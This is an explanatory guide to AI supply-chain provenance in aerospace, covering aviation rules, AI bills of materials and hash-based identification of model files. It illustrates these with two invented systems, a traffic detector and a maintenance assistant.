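# Tracing AI models, adapters, subcontractors and hosts in safety-relevant aerospace systems

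## The parts of an AI supply chain and the aviation rules that apply

An AI supply chain is the series of companies, files and services between the people who train an AI model and the people who act on its output. In aerospace, that output goes to airlines, maintenance organisations, aircraft manufacturers and air navigation providers. Here, *operator* means any of these organisations that uses the system and is responsible for its safety.

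Operators increasingly depend on AI models that other companies train, adapt and run. A vendor may start from a general model that anyone can download, pay a specialist firm to adapt it, and rent the computers that run it. Any of these companies can change what the system does, and the operator may have a contract with only one of them. Provenance is the record of where a model came from, who changed it and how it reached the place where it runs. Operators need it because a safety approval rests on tests of a particular version of the system, and the test results may no longer apply if the system has since changed. The need is strongest for safety-relevant uses, those in which a wrong or changed output could contribute to an unsafe condition, even if a person checks it.

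Two invented systems show how much supply chains can differ.

A manufacturer fits a light aircraft with a traffic detector, which consists of a forward-facing camera and a small computer. A vision model on the computer picks out other aircraft in the images so that the system can alert the pilot. The engineers who trained the model froze it before delivery, so it learns nothing in flight, and every aircraft of the type carries the same file until a mechanic loads a new one. A similar system exists. Guillaume Soudain, AI programme manager at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has spoken of an AI-based traffic detection system that might win certification early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

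The maintenance assistant is used on the ground. An airline's mechanics type in a fault message, and the assistant suggests likely causes and the manual pages to consult. The airline bought it from a vendor. It runs on an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, which the publisher lets anyone download. A subcontractor trained an adapter for the model on old maintenance records, and a cloud host runs the whole system. The mechanics see only a text box on a web page. If the assistant points them to the wrong component, they may replace a good part and leave the fault on the aircraft, so the use is safety-relevant even though a qualified person makes every decision.

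### What a working model consists of

People use "the model" to refer to an assembly of parts, and a change to any of them can change the output.

| Part | What it does | In the traffic detector | In the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Numbers learned in training, stored in files, that largely determine what a model does | One file from the manufacturer | The open-weight base model |
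| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour without replacing its files | None | The subcontractor's file |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered pieces on which a language model computes | None, though a step that resizes images does a similar job | Comes with the base model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the software puts ahead of each user's question | None | The vendor's text |
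| Safety filters | Programs that block or alter inputs and outputs | A cut-off that discards doubtful detections | The vendor's, the host's or both |
| Serving software | Loads the weights, does the arithmetic and returns the output | A fixed program on the aircraft's computer | The host's choice |
| Hardware | The chips that do the arithmetic | A fixed computer | Whatever machine the host assigns |

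A base model is a general model that others adapt to a particular task. Its weights, or parameters, are by far the largest part of it. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. A host can save memory by storing each parameter in half a byte, which shrinks the files to about 3.5 gigabytes but slightly alters every calculation. The host might regard this as a routine change, but the airline would then have a somewhat different model.

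The smaller parts of an AI system deserve as much attention as the model's weights. A system prompt is perhaps a page of text, and a vendor's employee can edit it in a minute. Suppose the prompt told a maintenance assistant to cite the current revision of the manual for every suggestion, and someone deletes that line to make the answers shorter. The weights haven't changed, but mechanics no longer get the citations that let them check the answers.

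### Who the parties are

The vendor is the company that has a contract with the operator. A subcontractor is paid to do part of the vendor's work, and the host is the company whose computers run the model. A fourth party is a supplier of the operator's supplier and has no contract with the operator. The name comes from purchasing departments, which call the vendor the "third party". For the airline with the maintenance assistant, the subcontractor and the cloud host are both fourth parties. The publisher of the base model is even further removed from the airline. It put files on a public site under a licence, and its staff may not know that an airline relies on them.

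One company can fill several of these roles. A cloud host may also supply the safety filters, and a vendor may host its own product. The traffic detector's manufacturer might do everything except build the chip. For the operator, it matters who can change each part and whether that company has to explain the change to them.

The tools for keeping track have names of their own:

- A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes.
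- A manifest is a list of all the files in a release with the hash of each.
- A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key or identity approved exactly these files.
- An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made, tested or ran a file.
- An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, adapters, data, software and services in an AI system.

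### Four forms of supply

How much of this an operator can use depends on how the model is delivered. Users reach a hosted model over a network and never hold its files, so they cannot fingerprint them.

| Form of supply | Who holds the files | Who can change the model | What the operator can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen file on board | The operator, in the aircraft | Whoever loads a new file during maintenance | The file itself |
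| Model the operator runs itself | The operator, on its own servers | The operator's own staff | The file and everything around it |
| Hosted snapshot | The host | The provider, which says it will not | Outputs, and the provider's statements |
| Hosted alias | The host | The provider, at any time | Outputs, and whatever notice the provider gives |

A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider says will stay fixed. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. An alias suits most customers because they get improvements without any work, but a snapshot suits an operator with a safety case, which needs to avoid silent updates. A silent update is a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that nobody discloses with a version and a date. Suppliers can prevent silent updates by sending a change notice, a written warning of what will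 change and when, before the change takes effect.

The operator has the weights of both a frozen file and a self-run model, but the two run in different environments. The computer in the aircraft stays as the manufacturer built it, while a server in an airline's data centre gets new drivers and serving software from an IT department that may not know about the safety case. The software around a snapshot may also change. The provider usually promises to keep the model version fixed, and an operator should ask whether that promise also covers the filters, the serving software and the numerical precision.

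The traffic detector is a frozen file. The maintenance assistant reaches the airline as a hosted model. Whether it behaves as a snapshot or an alias depends on what the vendor has arranged with the host, and the product name on the mechanics' screen doesn't show which. Because the base model is open-weight and the adapter is an ordinary file, the vendor could give the airline both, or at least their hashes. The assistant's fourteen gigabytes fit on a single server-grade chip, so the airline could also run it itself if it were willing to employ people to maintain it. None of this is possible with a proprietary model that its maker offers only over a network.

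### Why approval attaches to a configuration

Aviation used configuration control for this problem long before it used AI. Configuration control means identifying every part of a product, recording which set of parts the authority or the responsible organisation has approved, and assessing each change before allowing it. Parts have part numbers for this reason, and so does the software that mechanics load onto aircraft.

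Routine airworthiness work also depends on an aircraft's configuration. When an authority finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues a directive that orders a repair or an inspection, and an owner may apply to comply another way. Under the amendments proposed in EASA's *NPA 2025-02(C)* (2025), these alternatives also depend on configuration. An alternative meant for general use applies to aircraft "with defined configuration", and another company's approved modification can justify a departure from the original directive.

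Engineers test a system and collect evidence that it is safe, and the authority approves the system on that evidence. The approved configuration is therefore the exact set of files, settings and services on which the engineers gathered that evidence. If a part changes and the change is on record, engineers can compare the old and new versions, decide which tests still count and repeat the others. If nobody has identified the change, nobody can make that comparison. The new version may be just as safe, or safer, but nobody can show this, because the evidence behind the approval no longer supports the system in use.

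Changes to a machine learning model are harder to assess than changes to conventional avionics software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast functions that developers infer from data with functions that they hard-code from requirements. In conventional avionics, an engineer can trace each line of code to a requirement, so a change to one line gives some idea of which behaviour to test again. Model weights cannot be traced this way. A few minutes of further training can slightly change millions of them, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them whether a traffic detector has become worse at spotting gliders against cloud. Engineers have to test the model to find out, so they need to know when it has changed.

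EASA takes the same view. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes configuration control in AI assurance and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It adds that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. If that is right, an airline needs to know who trained each model and adapter and on which data, as well as the version number. It is least likely to find this out for a subcontractor's adapter.

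The two examples differ in what the authority approves. The traffic detector is equipment on an aircraft, so a certification authority assesses it. For the maintenance assistant, the authority oversees the airline's maintenance organisation, which uses the assistant as a tool, and may never have examined the assistant itself. EASA proposes deciding according to risk whether such tools need qualification, meaning a formal demonstration that they are fit to rely on. A tool may need none if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Where nobody checks the output that thoroughly and people still use it for safety-related work, EASA wants the tool qualified, with stricter demands as the risk grows. In practice, some mechanics verify the assistant's output by opening the manual and working through the fault tree from the beginning, while others rely on it and go straight to the component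 it named.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and applies across all sectors. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act treats aviation differently, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the details of that treatment in July 2026.

Article 2(2) concerns high-risk systems in products under an older group of sectoral laws, listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only Article 6(1) (the classification rule), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply directly to these systems. The list's entry for civil aviation safety is limited to drones. For crewed aircraft and most other aviation activity, the main provision is Article 108, which amends the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the Basic Regulation that underlies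 EU aviation safety law. When the European Commission makes detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must now take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

Article 108 originally placed this duty in the parts of the Basic Regulation on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus added it to seven more articles, on aircrew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Its drafters called the addition a technical correction. The Omnibus also brought forward the date for Articles 102 to 110 to 27 July 2026. The requirements will therefore apply as aviation rules, through aviation authorities, and an airline will not have to file the same evidence with two regulators.

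"Safety component" now has a tighter definition. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The traffic detector clearly qualifies, but the maintenance assistant is open to argument. The definition excludes systems that serve solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, but the new Article 6(1b) includes any system whose malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if it is meant for convenience. The airline could argue that a missed fault endangers passengers, and the vendor could reply that the mechanic and the manual are there to prevent that. If an airline keeps records only for "safety components", whether it has provenance records for the assistant would depend on how that dispute is resolved, which is a reason to use the wider notion of safety-relevant use.

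Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply it with models, tools or services to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. This requirement does not carry over to aviation, because Article 25 is not among the articles that Article 2(2) applies to aviation products, and it is outside the section that Article 108 brings into aviation rulemaking. EASA could still write a similar requirement into its own aviation rules. Until it does, an airline that wants information from its vendor's subcontractors has to obtain it by contract.

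### EASA's proposals and the industry standard

The AI Act leaves the aviation-specific detail to EASA. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (DS.AI), along with guidance and ready-made ways of complying. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gives its main topics as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the framework to each aviation domain. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave 2026 as the year for it, but AVweb still described it as yet to come in September. EASA's long list of affected regulations includes the rules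 on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and ground equipment, as well as Part-IS, the EU's information-security rules for aviation organisations.

Alongside the formal proposal, EASA maintains a Concept Paper, which it uses to give guidance and test ideas for later rules. EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the earlier issues to reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and Level 3, which is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it cooperates with one and may act under that person's oversight. Both examples would probably count as Level 1, where the guidance is oldest and most detailed. This helps the maintenance assistant less than it might seem, because EASA still listed large language models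 among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its September conference.

Neither document is binding yet. Operators can use them as a good guide to what inspectors will ask, but should not cite them as rules.

The corresponding engineering standard is also unfinished. Since 2019, EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical standards for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE International have worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October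 2026, the listing for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group in charge, still showed a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The standard's title has become more modest since the consultation draft, which was called a "process standard" for development and certification approval. The current title uses the word "considerations". Nobody can yet rely on the standard for an answer about reused models, such as a base model that another company trained for another purpose, because the text may change until publication. The working group also plans companion reports, due between December 2026 and June 2027, on human factors, information security, reinforcement learning, use cases and supporting information. None of their titles mentions reused or pre-trained models. This gap hardly matters for the traffic detector, which the manufacturer trained from scratch for one job, but it matters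 more for the maintenance assistant, which consists mostly of reused parts.

### The position in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was part of the rulemaking group behind EASA's first proposal, Halldale reports, along with companies such as Boeing, Thales and Amazon. SAE and EUROCAE also presented their draft standard at an FAA technical meeting. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The roadmap favours small steps, starting with low-risk uses, and relies on industry standards, so the delay to ED-324 is also a problem for the United States.

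It is less clear how an applicant should certify such a system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from September 2021 to September 2024, describes uncertainty about how to employ and certify these technologies with confidence. The research ended two years before publication, so the report is weak evidence of what the FAA would accept now. Where existing airworthiness standards do not fit a novel design, though, the FAA can write special conditions for that one product, and the maker of a traffic detector should probably expect to negotiate them. The agreed conditions would then apply to the configuration the maker submitted.

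## Listing every model and deciding how much evidence each use needs

An approval covers one configuration, so an operator must know which AI systems it has before it can check whether any has changed. In its September 2026 paper, EASA advises aviation authorities to start by identifying where people already use AI in safety-related work or propose to use it, including inside the authorities themselves. An airline can start the same way.

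### Finding the AI functions

Products bought as AI, such as the maintenance assistant, are easy to find because the purchasing department has a contract for each. Features that vendors add to existing software are much harder to find because they can arrive without a new contract or any notice to purchasing. A routine update may give a planning program that has scheduled inspections for ten years a button that predicts which parts will fail. A document viewer may start summarising manual revisions, and a summary that leaves out a changed torque value matters to safety even if nobody thought of the viewer as a safety tool.

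No single source covers every model in use. Release notes help identify new AI features only if the vendor describes them plainly. Network logs show which programs send data to AI providers, but not which features run through the vendor's own servers. It also helps if the airline asks each software vendor whether any function uses a trained model, and whether the vendor can switch one on without asking the airline. Mechanics, dispatchers and engineers know about the rest, such as a script a colleague wrote or a public chatbot on somebody's phone. They will only mention these if the airline doesn't punish them for it, as airlines know from incident reporting. The airline needs to repeat the search at each major software update and contract renewal.

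### Writing down what each output influences

The inventory should have one line per use, since one model can have several uses. For each use, the operator records the task, the decisions the output may influence, the permitted conditions of use and the prohibited uses. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants for much the same information.

The maintenance assistant gives the mechanic a component name and a manual page. This influences which part the mechanic removes first and which parts the stores send out. It might also influence whether a supervisor defers the defect and releases the aircraft that night, which the vendor probably never considered. If the airline doesn't want that, the inventory should explicitly exclude that use. If the vendor later adds a function that drafts the technical log entry, that new use needs its own line in the inventory, even though the model and the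 screen are the same.

### Levels of evidence and EASA's test for tools

EASA's AI levels describe how a person and a system share the work, so they don't determine how much evidence a use needs. A system that can miss an oncoming aircraft and one that can send a mechanic to the wrong component are probably both Level 1, even though their errors have different consequences.

For tools that approved organisations use, EASA's qualification test is the better guide. The result depends on whether somebody fully and independently verifies the output and, if not, on how great the risk is. EASA offers this as a principle for the rules of each aviation domain. The paper has no scale of qualification levels and doesn't define "fully" or "independently", so an airline that applies the test now is using its own judgement and should show its reasoning to its inspector early.

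The scheme below turns the test into working levels. No authority has issued it.

| Level | When it applies | Evidence the operator should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | A wrong output cannot plausibly reach a safety decision | A line in the inventory, and a fresh look when the feature changes |
| Verified use | The use is safety-relevant, and somebody fully and independently verifies every output | A bill of materials, and records showing that the verification happens |
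| Relied-on use | The use is safety-relevant, and people act on some outputs without that verification | Tests on the exact configuration in service, a bill of materials with no gaps in the parts that shape the output, and notice of changes |
| Certified equipment | The AI is part of an aircraft or another approved product | The evidence that the maker and the certification authority have agreed |

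The traffic detector belongs in the last row, because it is equipment and EASA's test is about tools. The test still helps explain why the pilot is a poor check on the detector. The pilot can look out and confirm an alert, but a missed glider produces no output to verify, and only a pilot who scans the sky as if the detector weren't there will see it. The test does apply directly to the tools the manufacturer uses to develop the detector. For example, if the engineers used another AI program to label the training images and a person inspected one label in twenty, the detector learned from output that nobody had fully verified.

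A licensed mechanic's checks on the maintenance assistant often fall short of what EASA's test requires, though the vendor will probably argue that they make qualifying the assistant unnecessary. A mechanic who opens the page the assistant cited can confirm that it exists and describes the component, but this isn't independent verification because the assistant chose the page. Similarly, a mechanic who tests only the three possible causes the assistant suggested could miss a fourth.

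Time pressure makes this worse. EASA warns that people may over-trust a system's outputs, that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. The airline's business case is worth reading because, if it includes savings that full verification would use up, the airline is planning for mechanics to rely on the assistant, whatever the procedure requires.

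An airline can measure how reliably mechanics catch the assistant's errors by having an instructor mix wrong suggestions with right ones in a training session. Suppose mechanics consult the assistant 10,000 times a year, 2% of its suggestions name the wrong component, and mechanics catch 90% of those. Then 20 of the 200 wrong suggestions would get through each year. The real number is probably higher, because people are more alert in an exercise than on a night shift.

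The airline could require mechanics to work through the fault tree before they open the assistant. That would count as independent verification, but it would lose most of the time the assistant saves. Otherwise, the airline should class the assistant as a relied-on use and gather the evidence that such a use needs.

### The fields of an AI bill of materials

Evidence about a system is only useful if the operator knows what the system contains. An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. Two SBOM file formats are widely used, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad. One is CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. Its version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's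 *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The other is SPDX, a Linux Foundation project with a profile for AI. Its next version, 3.1, went out for review in January 2026.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) also published 50 minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), in seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries drafted them with the European Commission. The elements are voluntary, and France's agency, ANSSI, expects them to change as AI does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

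| What the entry records | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 AI profile | G7 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and version | Name, version and a package address | Version and download location | Name, identifier, version and date |
| Who made it | Manufacturer and supplier, separately | Supplier | Producer, with several allowed |
| Fingerprint | Hashes | Checksums on files | Hash value and algorithm |
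| What it derives from | A "pedigree" of ancestors and descendants | Relationships between packages | Lineage, inside the model description |
| Training data | Datasets, in the model card or as separate components | A separate dataset profile | Ten elements, from provenance to licence |
| Known limits | Technical limitations, in the model card | An optional field | Inside the model description |
| What runs it | Software, hardware and services | Dependencies and runtime requirements | Infrastructure software, and a link to a hardware list |

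A model card is the publisher's description of a model's purpose, training, results and limits.

The version field needs care because model publishers often don't number their releases as software companies do. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains that the version on a public repository may be a branch, a tag or a commit, which is the identifier of one saved state of the files. A branch changes whenever the publisher updates it, so an operator should ask for the commit. Even a commit may not identify the exact model. The guide describes a repository with four compressed copies of the same language model, each at a different numerical precision and with its own package address. An entry that names only the repository doesn't identify which copy the host loaded.

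CycloneDX separates the company that built a model from the company that supplied it. In the guide's example, Alibaba Cloud is the manufacturer and Hugging Face, the public site that hosts the files, is the supplier. CISA asks for a single producer for each component, while the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several, so that one entry can name the companies that pre-trained and fine-tuned a model. An airline is better off listing the adapter as a separate component with its own producer, so that one company is responsible for each file.

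The pedigree field records a model's ancestry, including adapters, fine-tuning and compression. The guide's example of a fine-tuned model names the parent model but gives no version. A vendor who followed this example would tell the airline which family the model came from, but not which files it was built from.

SPDX has an optional field for safety risk. Its categories follow the EU's general method for assessing product safety, according to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment*. A "low" there is unrelated to aviation assurance levels, though an aviation reader could easily assume otherwise.

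System prompts and filters are easy to leave out of an inventory. CycloneDX reserves properties for tokenizers and prompts, but the G7 elements include tokenizers and filters only as examples under other headings and have no element for the system prompt. The G7 group also considered an element for a system's autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements.

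A vendor can meet the formal rules while disclosing very little. SPDX's *AI*, the profile's official page, lists one declared licence and one concluded licence for each AI package as the conditions for conformance. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* also requires a supplier, download location, version, purpose and release date, but makes the fields for limitations and model type optional. CISA's general guidance has no AI-specific fields and lets authors leave out files that are not code. Model weights are data, so a list could arguably meet that minimum without mentioning the model. An operator that asks a vendor for "an SPDX file" or "an SBOM" should therefore name the fields it wants.

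### How complete the lists are in practice

The largest measurement so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), gave discouraging results. It collected the records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. A free OWASP tool then built a CycloneDX list from each model's public page and scored it out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Every list had the format's required fields, but these are mostly details such as the format's name and a serial number, which give little information about the model.

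| Entry | Share of the 97,940 lists without it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 27% |
| Link to a code repository | 41% |
| Training or other datasets | 61% |
| Technical limitations | 83% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 90% |
| Description with real content | 99.8% |
| Intended use | 100% |

Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder. An airline that checked only whether the description field was filled in would have passed almost all the lists.

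The zero for intended use probably reflects a limit of the tool, since many publishers do write such a section. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 lists by hand, but against the tool's own score reports rather than the models' pages, so the check would not have caught information the tool missed. The shares for limitations and safety may be too low for the same reason. Whether the gaps come from the tool or the publishers, a vendor who generates lists with such a tool will pass them on.

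Where a model had both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49% of lists included technical limitations, compared with 7% where it had neither. A vendor can therefore check for a paper and a dataset as a quick first filter for base models. The study covers only public models, so it does not provide direct evidence about private files such as the subcontractor's adapter.

### A filled-in list for the maintenance assistant

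A blank field can mean that the author doesn't know the value, is withholding it or forgot to enter it. CISA now asks authors to separate "unknown" from "withheld", and says recipients may treat a list as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The G7 elements call for "unknown" where a producer gives no version or where the author can't access the file to compute a hash.

Here is what the airline might have after its first request to the vendor, with an action for each gap. The entries are invented.

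| Entry | What the vendor supplied | What the airline does about it |
|---|---|---|
| System and release | Maintenance assistant, release 4.2 | Nothing |
| Intended use | Suggests causes and manual pages for fault messages | Adds its own ban on using it to defer defects |
| Base model | Publisher, name and size (7 billion parameters) | Nothing |
| Base model version | Unknown | Asks for the commit, and sets aside published test results for the model until it arrives |
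| Base model hash | Unknown | Asks the vendor to have it computed where the model runs |
| Numerical precision | Unknown | Asks the host through the vendor, and repeats the tests if they ran at a different precision |
| Adapter's maker | The subcontractor, by name | Nothing |
| Adapter's version and hash | Unknown | Withholds approval for relied-on use |
| Adapter's training data | "Historic maintenance records"; aircraft types unknown | Tests each type in its fleet separately, and limits the assistant to types that pass |
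| Tokenizer | Unknown | Asks for the files and hashes along with the base model's commit |
| System prompt | Version 14; text withheld | Asks for a hash of the text and notice of edits, and tests that citations still appear |
| Vendor's filters | Version 3, with a list of blocked topics | Nothing |
| Host's filters | Unknown | Tests questions that a filter might block by mistake, such as those about the explosive cartridges in fire extinguishers |
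| Serving software and hardware | Unknown | Repeats a fixed set of test questions at intervals |
| Known limitations | Unknown | Writes its own from test results |
| Author and date of the list | The vendor, 2 November 2026 | Asks for a new list with each release |

The most serious gap is that the adapter is unidentified, because the adapter turns a general model into a maintenance tool. The subcontractor could replace it at any time, and the airline's test results would then be for a system no longer in use. The airline therefore has reason to refuse any use that relies on the tool until the vendor identifies the adapter. If mechanics actually worked through the fault tree first, the airline could accept the gap for a few months, provided it named someone to close it by a set date. Companies that have no contract with the airline hold some of the missing information, so the vendor may have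 to ask them for it.

The traffic detector's list would be shorter. Its manufacturer trained the model and has every file, so nearly all the fields should be filled in. CycloneDX lets an author mark a model's list of files as "complete", which the detector's manufacturer could do honestly but the assistant's vendor could not.

### Whether the lists are only paperwork

Engineers who have seen software inventories go out of date may object that these lists will too, and that they don't show how the models behave. Both objections have some merit.

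CISA recommends a new list with every software version so that the information stays current. For hosted services, it acknowledges that changes may be so frequent that the lists overwhelm both provider and customer, and it suggests interfaces that capture snapshots of the current state. A process tied to software releases will miss some changes to AI systems, because a vendor can swap an adapter or edit a prompt without a release. An operator should also keep the list from the day of approval, unchanged, as the record of the approved configuration. Software can compare it with each new list and flag every difference for an engineer.

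Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues argue in *TAIBOM* that model cards are self-reported and that SPDX and CycloneDX establish no cryptographic link between components and their descriptions. They propose signing and versioning every dataset, program and weights file, so that anyone can trace a deployed system back to its parts. Their comparison favours their own design and is based on reading the formats rather than on a trial. It also understates what CycloneDX can do, since that format has hashes and a pedigree field. But their main point holds, because a hash typed into a list proves nothing until someone else recomputes it from the file. They add that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure", since a signed file can still be a bad one.

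The lists contain almost no information about behaviour. Even a perfect list wouldn't show the airline how well the assistant diagnoses hydraulic faults, and the G7 group says that a list alone is not sufficient for security. Only tests can show behaviour, and the airline needs the list to know which system it tested. Suppose the assistant named the right component in 460 of 500 past faults, and the list gives the model's numerical precision as "unknown". If the host moves to new machines next month, the airline can't tell whether the precision has changed, so it can't tell whether the test result still applies.

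## Identifying model weights with hashes

A bill of materials lists the model that a supplier meant to deliver. An operator can check whether a particular file is that model by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the hash on record. The usual algorithm is SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes only one bit of the text, but the hash then begins 185f8db3 and the remaining characters also look unrelated.

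Most operating systems include a tool that computes a hash with one command. At a reading speed of one gigabyte a second, the maintenance assistant's 14 gigabytes would take 14 seconds. The same bytes give the same hash on any computer, and nobody has found a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. People have done this with the older algorithms MD5 and SHA-1, which some download pages still use.

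Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so a vendor that refuses to share its subcontractor's adapter can't give the same reason for withholding the hash. The hash also doesn't show how much the file has changed, since altering one weight changes the hash as much as replacing the whole model.

### Why a model needs a manifest

A language model is usually distributed as a folder of files. Publishers split large weights into pieces called shards, partly because hosting sites limit file size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face recommended pieces of about 20 gigabytes and refused files over 50. The folder for the assistant's base model might contain the following files.

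| File | What it holds | What a change to this file alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | The learned numbers | Alter any answer |
| Shard index | Which shard holds which weights | Stop the model loading, or load the wrong weights |
| Configuration | The model's dimensions and numerical settings | Make the loader build a slightly different model |
| Tokenizer | The table of word pieces and their numbers | Garble part names and fault codes before the model computes anything |
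| Chat template | The layout that combines standing instructions with a user's question | Drop the vendor's instructions or put them in the wrong place |
| Generation settings | How readily the model picks less likely words | Give mechanics different answers to the same question |
| Custom code | Programs that help build the model | Anything a program on that server can do |

Some models include custom code, and loading software often asks permission before running it. But an installer who grants permission once may not check the code again when the publisher updates it.

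One manifest should cover all of these files. Checking each file against a separate record is weaker, because every file can be genuine and the combination still wrong. For example, a host could pair the weights from one release with the tokenizer from the previous release. Red Hat makes this objection to signing files individually, and it applies equally to hashing them individually. In its demonstration, engineers signed the whole folder of an IBM model, then deleted only the configuration file. Verification failed although every weight was intact.

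They had also removed a hidden folder of version history before signing, because otherwise it would have counted as part of the model. An operator also has to decide which files belong to the model. The check should then confirm that every listed file matches and that the folder contains no unlisted files, since an extra code file could matter as much as an altered one.

Operators can use an existing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which covers weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit, with one signature over the manifest that lists them. NVIDIA uses this format for the models it hosts in its catalogue. The manifest is a file, so its hash can serve as one short identifier for the entire release. This works only if people copy the manifest exactly, because listing the same files in a different order changes the hash.

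The publisher's folder doesn't include the vendor's system prompt and filters. The airline's record needs separate hashes for these and for the adapter.

### From the trained model to the loaded file

Engineers rarely run a model from the same file that training produced. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, distinguishes the *trained model*, "obtained at the end of the learning/training phase", from the *inference model*, which is the trained model transformed to suit the target platform (the computer that will run it).

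For the traffic detector, the engineers first freeze the weights and strip out material that only training needs. They convert the result to a format that the onboard software can read, store the weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory, and compile everything for the detector's chip. Each step writes a new file. The engineers may call all of them "the detector model", but the hashes have nothing in common. An invented record, with each hash cut to eight characters for the page, might look like this:

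| File | Hash begins | Made from | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 3fa91c07 | Training run 112 | Training and freezing |
| Converted model | 81c4e2b6 | 3fa91c07 | Change of format |
| Quantised model | 5be07d19 | 81c4e2b6 | 16-bit numbers to 8-bit |
| Inference model | d27e4a83 | 5be07d19 | Compilation for the chip |
| File on the aircraft | d27e4a83 | d27e4a83 | Copying by a mechanic |

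The last two hashes are the same because copying shouldn't change a file. If the loading tool wraps the model in a package, the package has its own hash, so the record needs another row.

The "made from" column shows how the five files in the table are related. Nobody can tell from two hashes that one file came from the other, so the engineers have to record each file's source when they create it. A useful entry has both hashes, the tool and its version, the settings, the machine, the person responsible and the results of comparing the model before and after the change.

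EASA already expects most of this. Its objective IMP-04 is for applicants to identify every transformation after training, validate its effect on behaviour and performance, and identify the software tools and hardware that performed it. Objective CM-01 applies configuration management to the whole development record, including versions, baselines, change control and reproducibility. CM-01 doesn't mention hashes, so an applicant could use another method, though probably not one that takes less work.

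The best evidence for a link between two files comes from repeating the step that made one from the other. If a second engineer runs the same tool with the same settings on file 81c4e2b6 and gets 5be07d19, the link no longer depends only on the first engineer's account. Some tools write the date or a folder name into the output, which changes the hash but not the weights. In that case, the engineers can compare the weights number by number.

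EASA expects some purchased models to arrive ready to run, with an inference model the seller has verified on a target platform, and others to need transformation by the buyer. The assistant's base model needs transformation, so its chain of hashes starts with the publisher's files and continues through each change the vendor and the host made to them. A buyer of a ready-to-run model may receive only the final hash. If the published test results are for the trained model, the buyer has to ask the seller for the earlier hashes.

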